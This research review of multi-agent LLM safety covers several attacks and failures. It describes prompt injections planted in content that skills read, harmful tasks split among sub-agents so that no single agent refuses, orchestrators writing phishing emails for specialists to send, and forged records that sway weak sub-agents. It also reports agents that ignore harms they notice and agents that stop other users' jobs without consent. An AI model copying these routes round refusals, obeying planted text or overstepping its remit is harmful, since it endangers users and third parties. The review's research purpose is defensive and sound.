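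Before connecting two components, the developer checks that the guarantees of one cover the assumptions of the other. Suppose the invoice assistant's mailer assumes that its input contains no text from suppliers' files. A reader that returns free text cannot guarantee this, so the check fails before anyone runs the system. Testing the reader and mailer separately would not have revealed the mismatch.

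Components that exchange messages may have to rely on each other's guarantees. This circular reliance can work when the guarantees are that nothing forbidden will happen. Suppose each component meets its guarantee at every step as long as the others have met theirs through the previous step. Then no component can be the first to fail, because another would have to have failed earlier, so all the guarantees hold.

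Contracts about individual runs cannot express every security property. McLean explains why with a system that could produce any public output whatever its secret input, so its outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If the system is restricted to the runs in which it happens to publish the secret, its output always reveals the secret, even though each of those runs was possible before. Secrecy of this kind depends on what else the system could have done, which cannot be determined from a single log. A contract about a log of tool calls can therefore limit refunds, but it cannot require that a reply be independent of the user's private notes.

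Within these limits, a contract can hold even if the model is hostile. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove mathematically that each tool call respects a formal contract. Software outside the model checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agent must stay within a €2,000 budget and send a passport only to the approved consulate. If an injected email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the software blocks the call without needing to detect the injection.

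Ciliberto and colleagues also state when guarantees about separate tools still hold after the tools are combined. Running one tool must not change another's data in ways the other tool's guarantee did not allow for. For example, a merchant might charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel. The payment tool's guarantee still holds if its description already allows for such delayed charges. These guarantees depend on accurate descriptions of the tools and a contract that records what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed the method for one agent under one contract.

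A harder matter is what to promise about the model's own judgement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge and finds no general method of verifying systems with arbitrary connections between agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose promises that hold with a stated probability. If three layers of checks keep their promises with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

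Pr(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If three layers each have a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is at least 97%, even if their failures are related. This minimum falls as more components with the same 99% chance are added, to 80% for 20 components and to zero for 100.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, which violates the assumptions behind standard statistical methods, and a new model version requires new measurements. Their proposal covers a single agent, and they consider the most important remaining work to be extending it to messages between agents.

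Attackers also choose the inputs on which a component's guarantee is most likely to fail. In his November 2025 post, Willison describes an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore does not guarantee safety against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

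A developer can make guarantees only about what the harness lets through. The invoice reader's contract could limit it to reading one file and answering "yes" or "no", but could not guarantee that the answer is correct. The mailer's contract would therefore have to allow for a wrong "yes", and any resulting payment would need a separate check.

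## How often do harmless skills become harmful together?

Spera's theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, but not how often real ones do. To find out, Wang and colleagues built a set of measurements called SkillReact. They estimate that about 4% of the skill pairs they examined in one public registry combine into a real risk. However, installing a risky pair did not make the models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests.

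### Counting risky pairs

Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Their software searched each skill's instructions and code for text that suggests any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials, starting other programs or sending data over the network. They drew up ten forbidden combinations, including reading files and sending data, which is also the combination in Spera's three-node example.

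By this rule, 869 of the 1,520 skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.

If a user installs both skills in a pair, the agent can use the capabilities of both. Wang and colleagues therefore merged the two lists of capabilities and applied the same ten rules to the result. They flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

The rule deliberately flags too many pairs so that it misses few real risks. It can count a capability that a skill's text merely mentions, for example in a sentence saying that the skill needs no access keys. A language model also labelled 50 of the skills, and its labels for file reading matched the software's barely more often than chance. This matters because 71.6% of the flagged pairs combine file reading with sending data. The 22.25% is therefore only the share of pairs that deserve a closer look.

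### From flagged matches to risky pairs

A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. To find out how many were real risks, the researchers sampled 20 matches for each of the ten combinations. Two language models judged all 200, and then a human auditor examined each one. A match counted as a real risk if both skills truly had the capabilities in question and some plausible use of them could lead to the harm.

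The auditor accepted 39 of the 200 examples. Some combinations are much more common in the registry than others, so the researchers weighted the results by frequency and estimated an overall acceptance rate of 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. The combination of reading files and sending data accounts for 43% of all matches, and the auditor accepted only 2 of its 20 examples. One more acceptance there would have raised the overall rate by about two percentage points.

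The 18.2% is a share of flagged matches, not of pairs. It leaves out the 164,500 pairs the rule did not flag, and it counts a pair with three matches three times. Converting it into a share of pairs requires knowing how the real matches are spread across pairs. Suppose ten flagged pairs produce 17 matches, of which three are real. Three of the ten pairs are risky if each real match belongs to a different pair, but only one is risky if all three belong to the same pair.

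Wang and colleagues did not measure this spread. They assume that real risks make up the same share of flagged pairs as of flagged matches, which gives

22.25% × 18.2% ≈ 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600.

The share would be 6.78% if every real match belonged to a different pair. It could also be lower than 4%, because some forbidden combinations contain others. A pair that can use credentials, read files and send data matches at least three forbidden combinations, so a few very risky pairs may account for many of the real matches.

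The audit's main weakness is that one person did all of it and saw both models' verdicts before deciding. A larger sample would not fix this. The auditor upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed, which may mean that those verdicts were right or that seeing them influenced the auditor.

Even 4% would matter to someone who installs many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. But a single skill may be enough to put many users at risk, since the same over-inclusive rule flagged 57% of the skills on their own.

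### Can data pass from one skill to the other?

Two skills' capabilities may look dangerous together even when an agent has no way to pass the first skill's output to the second. KnotScryer, the system Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, therefore links two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input. It found 612 risky chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked as clean.

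The researchers tested every chain by planting instructions in outside content that its first skill would read. The user's request only started that skill. Across three harnesses and three models, the agents completed the harmful chain in 79.2% of cases, with up to two attempts at each. The researchers also tested a simpler method that links skills by broad risk labels, somewhat as SkillReact does. With the model GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of tests on a sample of that method's links, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's chains.

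KnotScryer's 612 chains are, however, far from a full count. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, the simpler method produced 829,462 links and KnotScryer produced 13 chains. The sampled links worked least often on a harness called OpenCode, at 1.6%, but even that rate would mean about 13,000 working links among the popular skills. KnotScryer's strict conditions make its warnings more reliable but also seem to exclude most of the combinations an attacker could use.

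Cisco's scanner, which checks skills one at a time, had flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains. Only 84 chains (13.7%) consisted entirely of skills it rated safe. But a flag on one skill does not reveal the chain it belongs to, and scanners of this kind also flag many harmless skills.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the combination is necessary in *Agent Smith in Action*, using tools instead of skills. They scanned 10,121 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Their scanner reported 27,123 possible flaws, and 31% of these reports (not 31% of servers) involved several tools on the same server.

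The researchers then tried to reproduce 150 of the reports, from a sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 flaws that needed one tool and 19 that needed several. The 19 came from nine servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of the 19 sequences, with the same starting conditions and privileges, the harm never occurred, so the combination was necessary in these cases. However, the analysts called the tools themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a model would call them in that order.

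### Do models act on risky pairs?

Wang and colleagues tested this on several models by showing them the text of two skills and openly asking them to download a script and run it, which one of the ten forbidden combinations makes possible. The models could use a command line without asking for approval. The researchers recorded the commands each model issued, whether or not the script ran.

Claude Haiku 4.5 began the task in all 39 trials, which covered 13 pairs, and issued both commands in 36 trials. A repeat test ran three pairs on three Claude models, in a fresh environment that ruled out any influence from earlier settings. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine of its trials, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Opus 4.7 refused once, and in the other eight trials it issued the download command but not the command to run the script.

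Six models from other companies received the same request without any tools, so they could only agree or refuse in words. Three agreed in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max agreed fully in one.

This ranking does not hold in general. In 81 other trials, the models received short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, and the requests covered three kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6 attempted harm most often, in 10 of its 27 trials, compared with 4 for Haiku 4.5 and 3 for an older Opus. None of the models acted on a harmful instruction that arrived as a prompt injection. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, planted instructions succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 75.1% of cases. The attacks and actions differed, so a model's refusals in one set of trials are weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

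All of these trials had skills installed, so they cannot show whether the skills made any difference. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control on the six non-Claude models. They kept the request to download and run a script the same and changed only the skills, with three runs per model:

| Installed skills | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
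| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills, and the risky pair had no more effect than an unrelated one. The explicit request was enough to produce the 11 harmful responses in the last row, so they are not evidence that the pair was to blame. Haiku's 39 attempts may not have depended on the skills either, because its command line could download and run a script without them. But Haiku was not among the models in the control, and it might have behaved differently without the skills.

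With 18 responses in each row, the control is too small to show that installing skills makes models safer. It also tests only openly harmful requests. A combination of skills could matter more when the user asks for something ordinary and the harm comes from how the agent uses its skills.

### When the user asks for something ordinary

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 cases to test this. Each case pairs a skill that can only find things with a skill that can change them, in a simulated environment of files, devices, networks and user permissions. A trial counts as harmful only if the second skill changes the target that the first one found. Trials in which the model only describes a harmful action, or uses both skills on unrelated targets, do not count.

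Nine models attempted each case five times under each condition. When both skills were installed, the request was either neutral or explicit. Neutral requests described a task in ordinary language, with no instruction to connect the skills. Explicit requests included an instruction to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. The table gives the percentage of harmful trials.

| Model | Finding skill alone | Changing skill alone | Both, neutral request | Both, explicit request |
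|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.0 | 1.3 | 30.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| **Average** | **0.0** | **1.4** | **33.6** | **35.9** |

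The experiment shows that several models will connect two limited skills in a harmful way without being told to. An explicit instruction to do so raised the average by only about two percentage points. The low figures for single skills follow partly from the definition of harm, because a skill that only finds things cannot change them, and a skill that only changes things lacks the target that the other skill would supply. The experiment therefore does not show that two skills are more dangerous than one skill with both abilities.

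Harm rates varied much more between models than between the two requests. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of neutral trials, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.4. The researchers designed every case so that a harmful connection was possible, so the 33.6% average does not estimate how often ordinary users would come to harm.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues offered five models a harmful skill to install, with or without an endorsement from another skill that appeared to review security. The models ranked very differently this time. Opus 4.5, which had caused no harm in the neutral trials above, installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with an endorsement and in none without one. The endorsement raised the average installation rate across the five models from 1.1% to 83.9%. But a security reviewer that endorses a harmful skill already fails at its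 task, so it is a poor example of a harmless component.

The researchers also asked ten models to decide on 118 risky requests, in areas such as finance and privacy. The models approved 15.7% when the surrounding text was irrelevant, 27.0% when it gave ordinary background about the request but no assessment, and 34.0% when a skill had given a favourable assessment that did not authorise anything. Most of the increase from 15.7% to 34.0% therefore did not depend on one skill affecting another. In a subset of 52 cases, the approval rate was 35.1% with ordinary background but only 18.4% when a skill reported plain findings.

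### Does the choice of skills matter?

The best evidence that it does comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*. They gave agents harmless requests, such as checking a configuration file for missing settings, and varied how they chose the two installed skills. They did not modify the skills. For each method of choosing, they tested 70 pairs against each of eight kinds of harm:

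| How the researchers chose the pair | Cases in which the agent did harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| By similarity to the topic of the harm | 7.1% |
| So that each skill supplied part of what the harm requires | 17.0% |

The requests were harmless under all three methods, so the combination itself probably contributes to the difference between 3.1% and 17.0%. This fits with Wang and colleagues' control. If the user spells out a harmful task, a model willing to do it will try whatever skills are available, but after a harmless request the available skills can affect what the agent does next. The 17.0% still describes pairs that researchers selected to be dangerous. The 3.1% is closer to what chance would produce, though it also comes from tasks built around particular harms.

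Having more skills does not seem to be enough to make agents break rules more often. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 288 ordinary business tasks and between 49 and 73 skills, depending on the type of business. On the OpenClaw harness, the agents broke a rule of the task, for example by sending restricted information to the wrong recipient, in 31.9% of runs. When the researchers added randomly chosen skills from the same field, the figure fell to 26.4%. But they drew only one random sample and added at most three skills to each collection, so adding many more might have a different effect. The 31.9% also counts every violation, including any that a single skill or the model alone would have caused.

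Chance matters less when an attacker writes the skills. Zhu and colleagues assembled 213 attacks that spread a harmful aim across several skills, keeping only cases that had already worked. These attacks succeeded in 89.4% of trials on average, but because of that selection, the figure does not show how common such attacks are.

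## Does splitting a task among sub-agents make misuse easier?

The main protection against a malicious user is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Dividing the work among sub-agents could strengthen this protection, because each agent has a chance to recognise the harm and stop. It could also weaken the protection, because each agent may see too little of the task to notice anything wrong, for example if each prepares only one part of a forged invoice.

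Users can split a task themselves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents that refuse a whole harmful task refuse far less often when they receive its parts separately. If the user instead gives the whole request to an orchestrator, at least one agent sees all of it, and the effect of splitting the task is harder to predict.

### Thirteen arrangements of the same model

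The most systematic test is *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). It used three sets of harmful requests designed for single agents: 100 web-browser tasks such as phishing and fraud (BrowserART), 44 tasks on a desktop computer (OS-Harm) and 160 requests for malicious code (RedCode-Gen). It kept the requests and scoring rules the same and changed only how the agents divided the work, communicated and shared memory. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

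The researchers used 13 arrangements. One was a single agent with every tool. Three paired an orchestrator with one executor, which received a general goal, a detailed list of actions or one action at a time. In another three, the orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists with different tools. When there were four in the browser, for example, one could only click and another could only fill in text. Two more connected four specialists, either in a chain, where each passed its output to the next, or as peers that could delegate to one another. The last four gave the agents more memory.

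Each attempt had one of four outcomes: the system refused during planning, refused after delegating work, took a harmful action without finishing the task, or completed the task. Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, the study's main model, completed.

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
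|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator, one executor with a general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator, one executor with a detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator, one executor given single actions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Orchestrator, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
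| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In the browser, adding two specialists nearly quadrupled the completion rate for harmful tasks, while adding a single executor halved it. In coding, every team had a lower completion rate than the single agent. Among the teams of four, the one with an orchestrator was the riskiest in the browser but the safest in coding, where the chain completed more than twice as many harmful tasks as it did.

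Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the browser, the peers' 7% is only three tasks fewer than the single agent's 10%, and on the desktop, 4.5% is two tasks out of 44. The overall direction is clearer, since GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks in a team than alone in 27 of 36 comparisons, including the memory variants.

A developer would not discover this by testing how well a system does legitimate work. In the browser, the teams with an orchestrator and specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the single agent's 93%. The teams of peers completed far fewer harmful tasks than the orchestrated teams, but also only 81% of the harmless ones. In coding, however, the orchestrated specialists were worse than the single agent at legitimate work and complied with harmful requests more often.

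### Refusals during planning and afterwards

The extra checkpoints did catch some harmful requests. This table gives the percentage of requests that GPT-4o refused at each stage.

| Arrangement | Browser, planning | Browser, later | Coding, planning | Coding, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 2.5 |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 40.0 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| Orchestrator, four specialists | 45.0 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 |
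| Chain | 53.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 26.2 |
| Peers | 78.0 | 4.0 | 33.1 | 26.9 |

In coding, many refusals moved from planning to execution. With two specialists, the execution stage stopped about 42% of the requests that had passed planning. This did not make up for the refusals lost at planning, so the total share of requests refused fell from 87% to 50%. In the browser, the execution stage stopped only 2 of the 60 requests that had passed planning.

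One example shows why specialists rarely refuse browser tasks. The user asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when working alone. As an orchestrator, it wrote the deceptive message itself and told its specialists to enter the recipient, subject and text, then click "send". A specialist can sometimes tell what a malicious program is for when told to write part of it, but an instruction to click a button gives it almost nothing to judge.

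Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain did so badly in coding because its order of design, coding, review and testing resembles normal engineering. By the time a harmful request reaches the second agent, it looks like an approved specification.

### Some models were barely affected

The division mattered much less for some models than for GPT-4o. Hagag and colleagues ran five other models on the browser tasks, with these completion rates in per cent:

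| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists | Chain | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

The columns for two and four specialists show teams with an orchestrator. In coding, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks alone or in any team with an orchestrator, and two of 160 in a chain. Hagag and colleagues attribute the difference between models to safety training, which may let a stronger model recognise harm from partial information. The models also differ in general ability, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to safety training.

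On the desktop, even GPT-5.4 completed five of 44 harmful tasks alone, seven with an orchestrator and one executor, and three with four specialists. Completion rates can also leave out harm done in unfinished tasks. In the browser, when GPT-5.4 acted as an orchestrator that gave one executor a detailed plan, it finished only 3% of the harmful tasks but took some harmful action in another 25%, up from 3% when it worked alone.

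### Is the narrow view to blame?

Hagag and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to what each agent sees. Specialists see only their own instructions, and orchestrators divide up the task without assessing its safety, so no agent checks the whole task. Peers can see the full goal and refuse it, which would explain their low rate of harm in the browser.

A narrow view can explain why the specialists didn't stop a harmful task, but not why the orchestrators let it through. Every orchestrator received the user's full request. In the browser, GPT-4o refused 94% of requests during planning when it directed one executor with a general goal, and 40% when it directed two specialists. The orchestrator's view was the same in both cases. Giving out work one action at a time doesn't explain the drop either, because an orchestrator that did this with a single executor still refused 82% during planning.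 (An orchestrator that sees the whole request can also go wrong because of corrupted evidence from a sub-agent, the problem studied in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026).)

The memory experiments test more directly whether narrow views are the main problem. If they were, shared memory should have reduced the harm, because it let every agent see the others' actions and reasoning. For GPT-4o, moving from private to shared memory raised the completion rate in four of six combinations of setting and team, left one unchanged and lowered one. The rate fell among peers in coding, from 20.6% to 15.0%, and rose most with an orchestrator in coding, from 17.5% to 23.8%. For Llama 70B with an orchestrator in the browser, it rose from 35% to 45%.

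Information may therefore help less than expected once the request has been turned into a list of subtasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer. The users' requests were harmless and the danger came from the environment, such as a phishing email, so the setting is close to misuse but not the same. The test used 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but never refused as a sub-agent. When the model worked alone again on the original requests, it did harm in 27.9% of the tasks, compared with 79.1% when it received the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks instead.

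The list of steps seems to have hidden the user's intention from the model, even though the model saw every subtask at once. When the researchers asked the model to infer that intention from the list and used its answer as the request, it did harm in 86.1% of tasks. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers selected cases in which the team had failed.

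Ding and colleagues also varied how much work the orchestrator handed over at a time. The orchestrator refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask could contain up to two actions, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in a single subtask. A broader instruction makes the orchestrator spell out the plan, which makes the danger easier to see.

There is also good evidence that orchestrators can make a system safer. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in several public frameworks for building agent teams. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, a single agent fully completed 57.3% of the tasks, while orchestrated teams completed 19% in LangGraph and 29% in Magentic-One. The planner stopped most of the requests in LangGraph, and the sub-agents stopped about half in Magentic-One. On another set of tasks,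 which involved running risky code, Magentic-One was less safe than the single agent, completing 83.7% against 62.5%.

The frameworks differ in their instructions as well as their structure, so we can't attribute these results to the orchestrator alone. They do show that a checkpoint is effective only if a refusal stops the task. Magentic-One had no instruction to stop if its planner refused, so it passed the task to the sub-agents anyway. Arora and colleagues also found that the orchestrator occasionally gave work to another sub-agent after one refused.

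The experiments support the worry that splitting a task makes misuse easier more than the hope that extra agents add checks. Agents' limited view of the task doesn't fully explain this, because often one agent saw everything and still didn't refuse. Hagag and colleagues' design cannot isolate the reason, because adding specialists changes the orchestrator's instructions and how tools are divided, as well as what each agent sees. The browser, coding and desktop settings also differ in all these ways, so it is hard to say why their rankings disagree. The study did not include dedicated monitors, which might catch what the working agents miss.

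### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Another possible cause is that agents in a team treat safety as someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in tasks with no malicious user. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build programs that each had two goals that could not both be met. One program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. The other had to recommend news articles that attracted many views but contained little misinformation.

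In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. On the sepsis task, the safety score was the share of cases the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, a team scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the other two models. No model had a small gap on both tasks. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

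A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. Teams were less likely to do these things. When agents did notice harm, some ignored it, argued that it was acceptable or said that another agent should deal with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

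These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, where the link was not statistically significant. Even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed whether the agents tested and fixed the program.

The researchers also tried to make the teams safer. The table shows the estimated change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team across all five models.

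| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Make one coder responsible for safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Use both the safety lead and the document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead could change any file. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal on the sepsis task but did not help Opus 4.6 at all. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions were about safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not close the sepsis gap either. A checkpoint seems to work better when one agent is responsible for examining the whole result and can change it.

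Srinivasan and colleagues tested something closer to misuse by asking agents to write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another model judged the proposals from teams running Opus 4.1 to be less ethical than those from a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation raised the teams' score above the single agent's. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones. The experiment builds on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical standards less closely.

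### One agent for each user

In the teams discussed so far, all the agents worked for the same person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had their own agent. None of the users was malicious, but they competed for limited resources. The 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

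The shared agent usually produced better results for the group. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other. The separate agents did worse partly because many of them did nothing. As groups grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

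Missing information caused only some of the failures. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, and in some scenarios the relevant facts arrived over several calls. When Opus 5's team failed to find a patient a timely appointment in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end 80% of the time. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

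In the group orders and bookings, information did arrive too late. Other agents almost always sent the user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of cases, against 45.5% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference: the request was honoured in 47.4% of cases. In the computing task, however, a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first did better than the shared agent in groups of four and eight.

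Separate agents can still be better for confidentiality, because a shared agent must see everyone's requests. But they also need limits on what they can do to one another. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, although no user had asked them to harm anyone. The harness could prevent this by letting each agent control only its own user's jobs. That might worsen the group's result, since runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

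## Does a weak sub-agent lower the safety of the whole system?

An attacker who cannot make an agent follow instructions may still be able to make it accept false information. For example, the attacker could place a forged notice of a supplier's new bank account in the invoice assistant's folder. The notice contains no instructions, so a filter for injected instructions won't catch it. Limiting the reader's permissions doesn't help either, because its job is to report account numbers. The company must rely on a model to detect the forgery, and that model is often the smallest one in the system because the company wants to save money.

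Wang and Mannby's *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026) tests what happens when the agent that reads the files is weaker than the agent it reports to.

### Forged records among genuine ones

Wang and Mannby used 180 facts from short fictional passages, so that no model could answer from memory. Each fact came with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two characters had designed a treaty. The agents had to find the answer in a folder of files. The researchers left the genuine record there and added forged ones that supported the wrong answer.

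Each forgery had two visible signs that it was false. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the archive reference that every genuine record carried. The forgeries came in several forms:

- A *correction* announces that someone has amended the earlier record.
- A *gloss* is a note, signed by a senior archivist, claiming that people have misread the record.
- In the *volume* attack, several later sources repeat the false version.
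- The *stacked* attack combines all three, with five forged documents in a folder of 35 files.

An error counted only if the agent answered correctly without the forgery and then gave the attacker's answer with it. The orchestrator and sub-agent were Opus 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The researchers also wrote a simple harness of about 200 lines so they could control details that are fixed in the two products. The table shows the number of errors in 180 trials.

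| Harness and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weak model reads alone | Strong model delegates to weak | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The simple harness gave a similar result with the volume attack. Strong models made no errors in 540 trials when they did the reading themselves. They made 11 errors in 540 trials when they delegated to an equally strong model, and 553 in 900 when they delegated to a weaker one.

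### Is the weak reader to blame, or the delegation?

Two results suggest that the errors came from having a weak model read the forgery, rather than from details getting lost in messages during delegation. When the folder contained no forgery, delegating to the weak model produced no errors in 180 trials in either product. Delegating to a model as capable as the one handing off the work produced almost no errors, even with the forgery present.

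The wording of the task could also matter, because a model that reads the files itself has to choose between two names, while an orchestrator tends to ask its sub-agent for a summary. Wang and Mannby could match the wording only in their own harness. But the equal sub-agents also got their instructions from an orchestrator, so the wording is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

How a false report arrives affects whether models accept it. In a separate test, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when the same text arrived as a message from a fellow agent. Orchestrators seem to treat a sub-agent's report more as evidence than as opinion.

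The researchers repeated the stacked attack in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Across the three, strong models that read alone made no errors in 59 trials, while delegation led to 32 errors in 60.

### What the summary leaves out

A careful reader can catch these forgeries by noticing that they lack *provenance*, a record of where the information came from. When Opus 5 opened the stacked forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports included this warning. As orchestrator, Opus 5 accepted the false answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the warning (64%) and 21 of the 96 that included it (22%). In those 21 trials, Opus 5 failed too, because it had the warning and still accepted the forgery.

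Missing provenance does not explain every error. With the gloss, only 55 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned the problem, but the orchestrator's error rate was low either way, at 7% when the report mentioned it and 13% when it didn't. That difference could easily be chance.

Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates loses the occasion to check a claim, even if it still can. In Claude Code, Opus 5 made tool calls in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the stacked folder itself, compared with 3.2 when it delegated. A model that compares several files has more chances to notice that a "correction" is older than the record it corrects. Their suggestion would also explain why the attack failed in a code repository, where one search command can check a claim.

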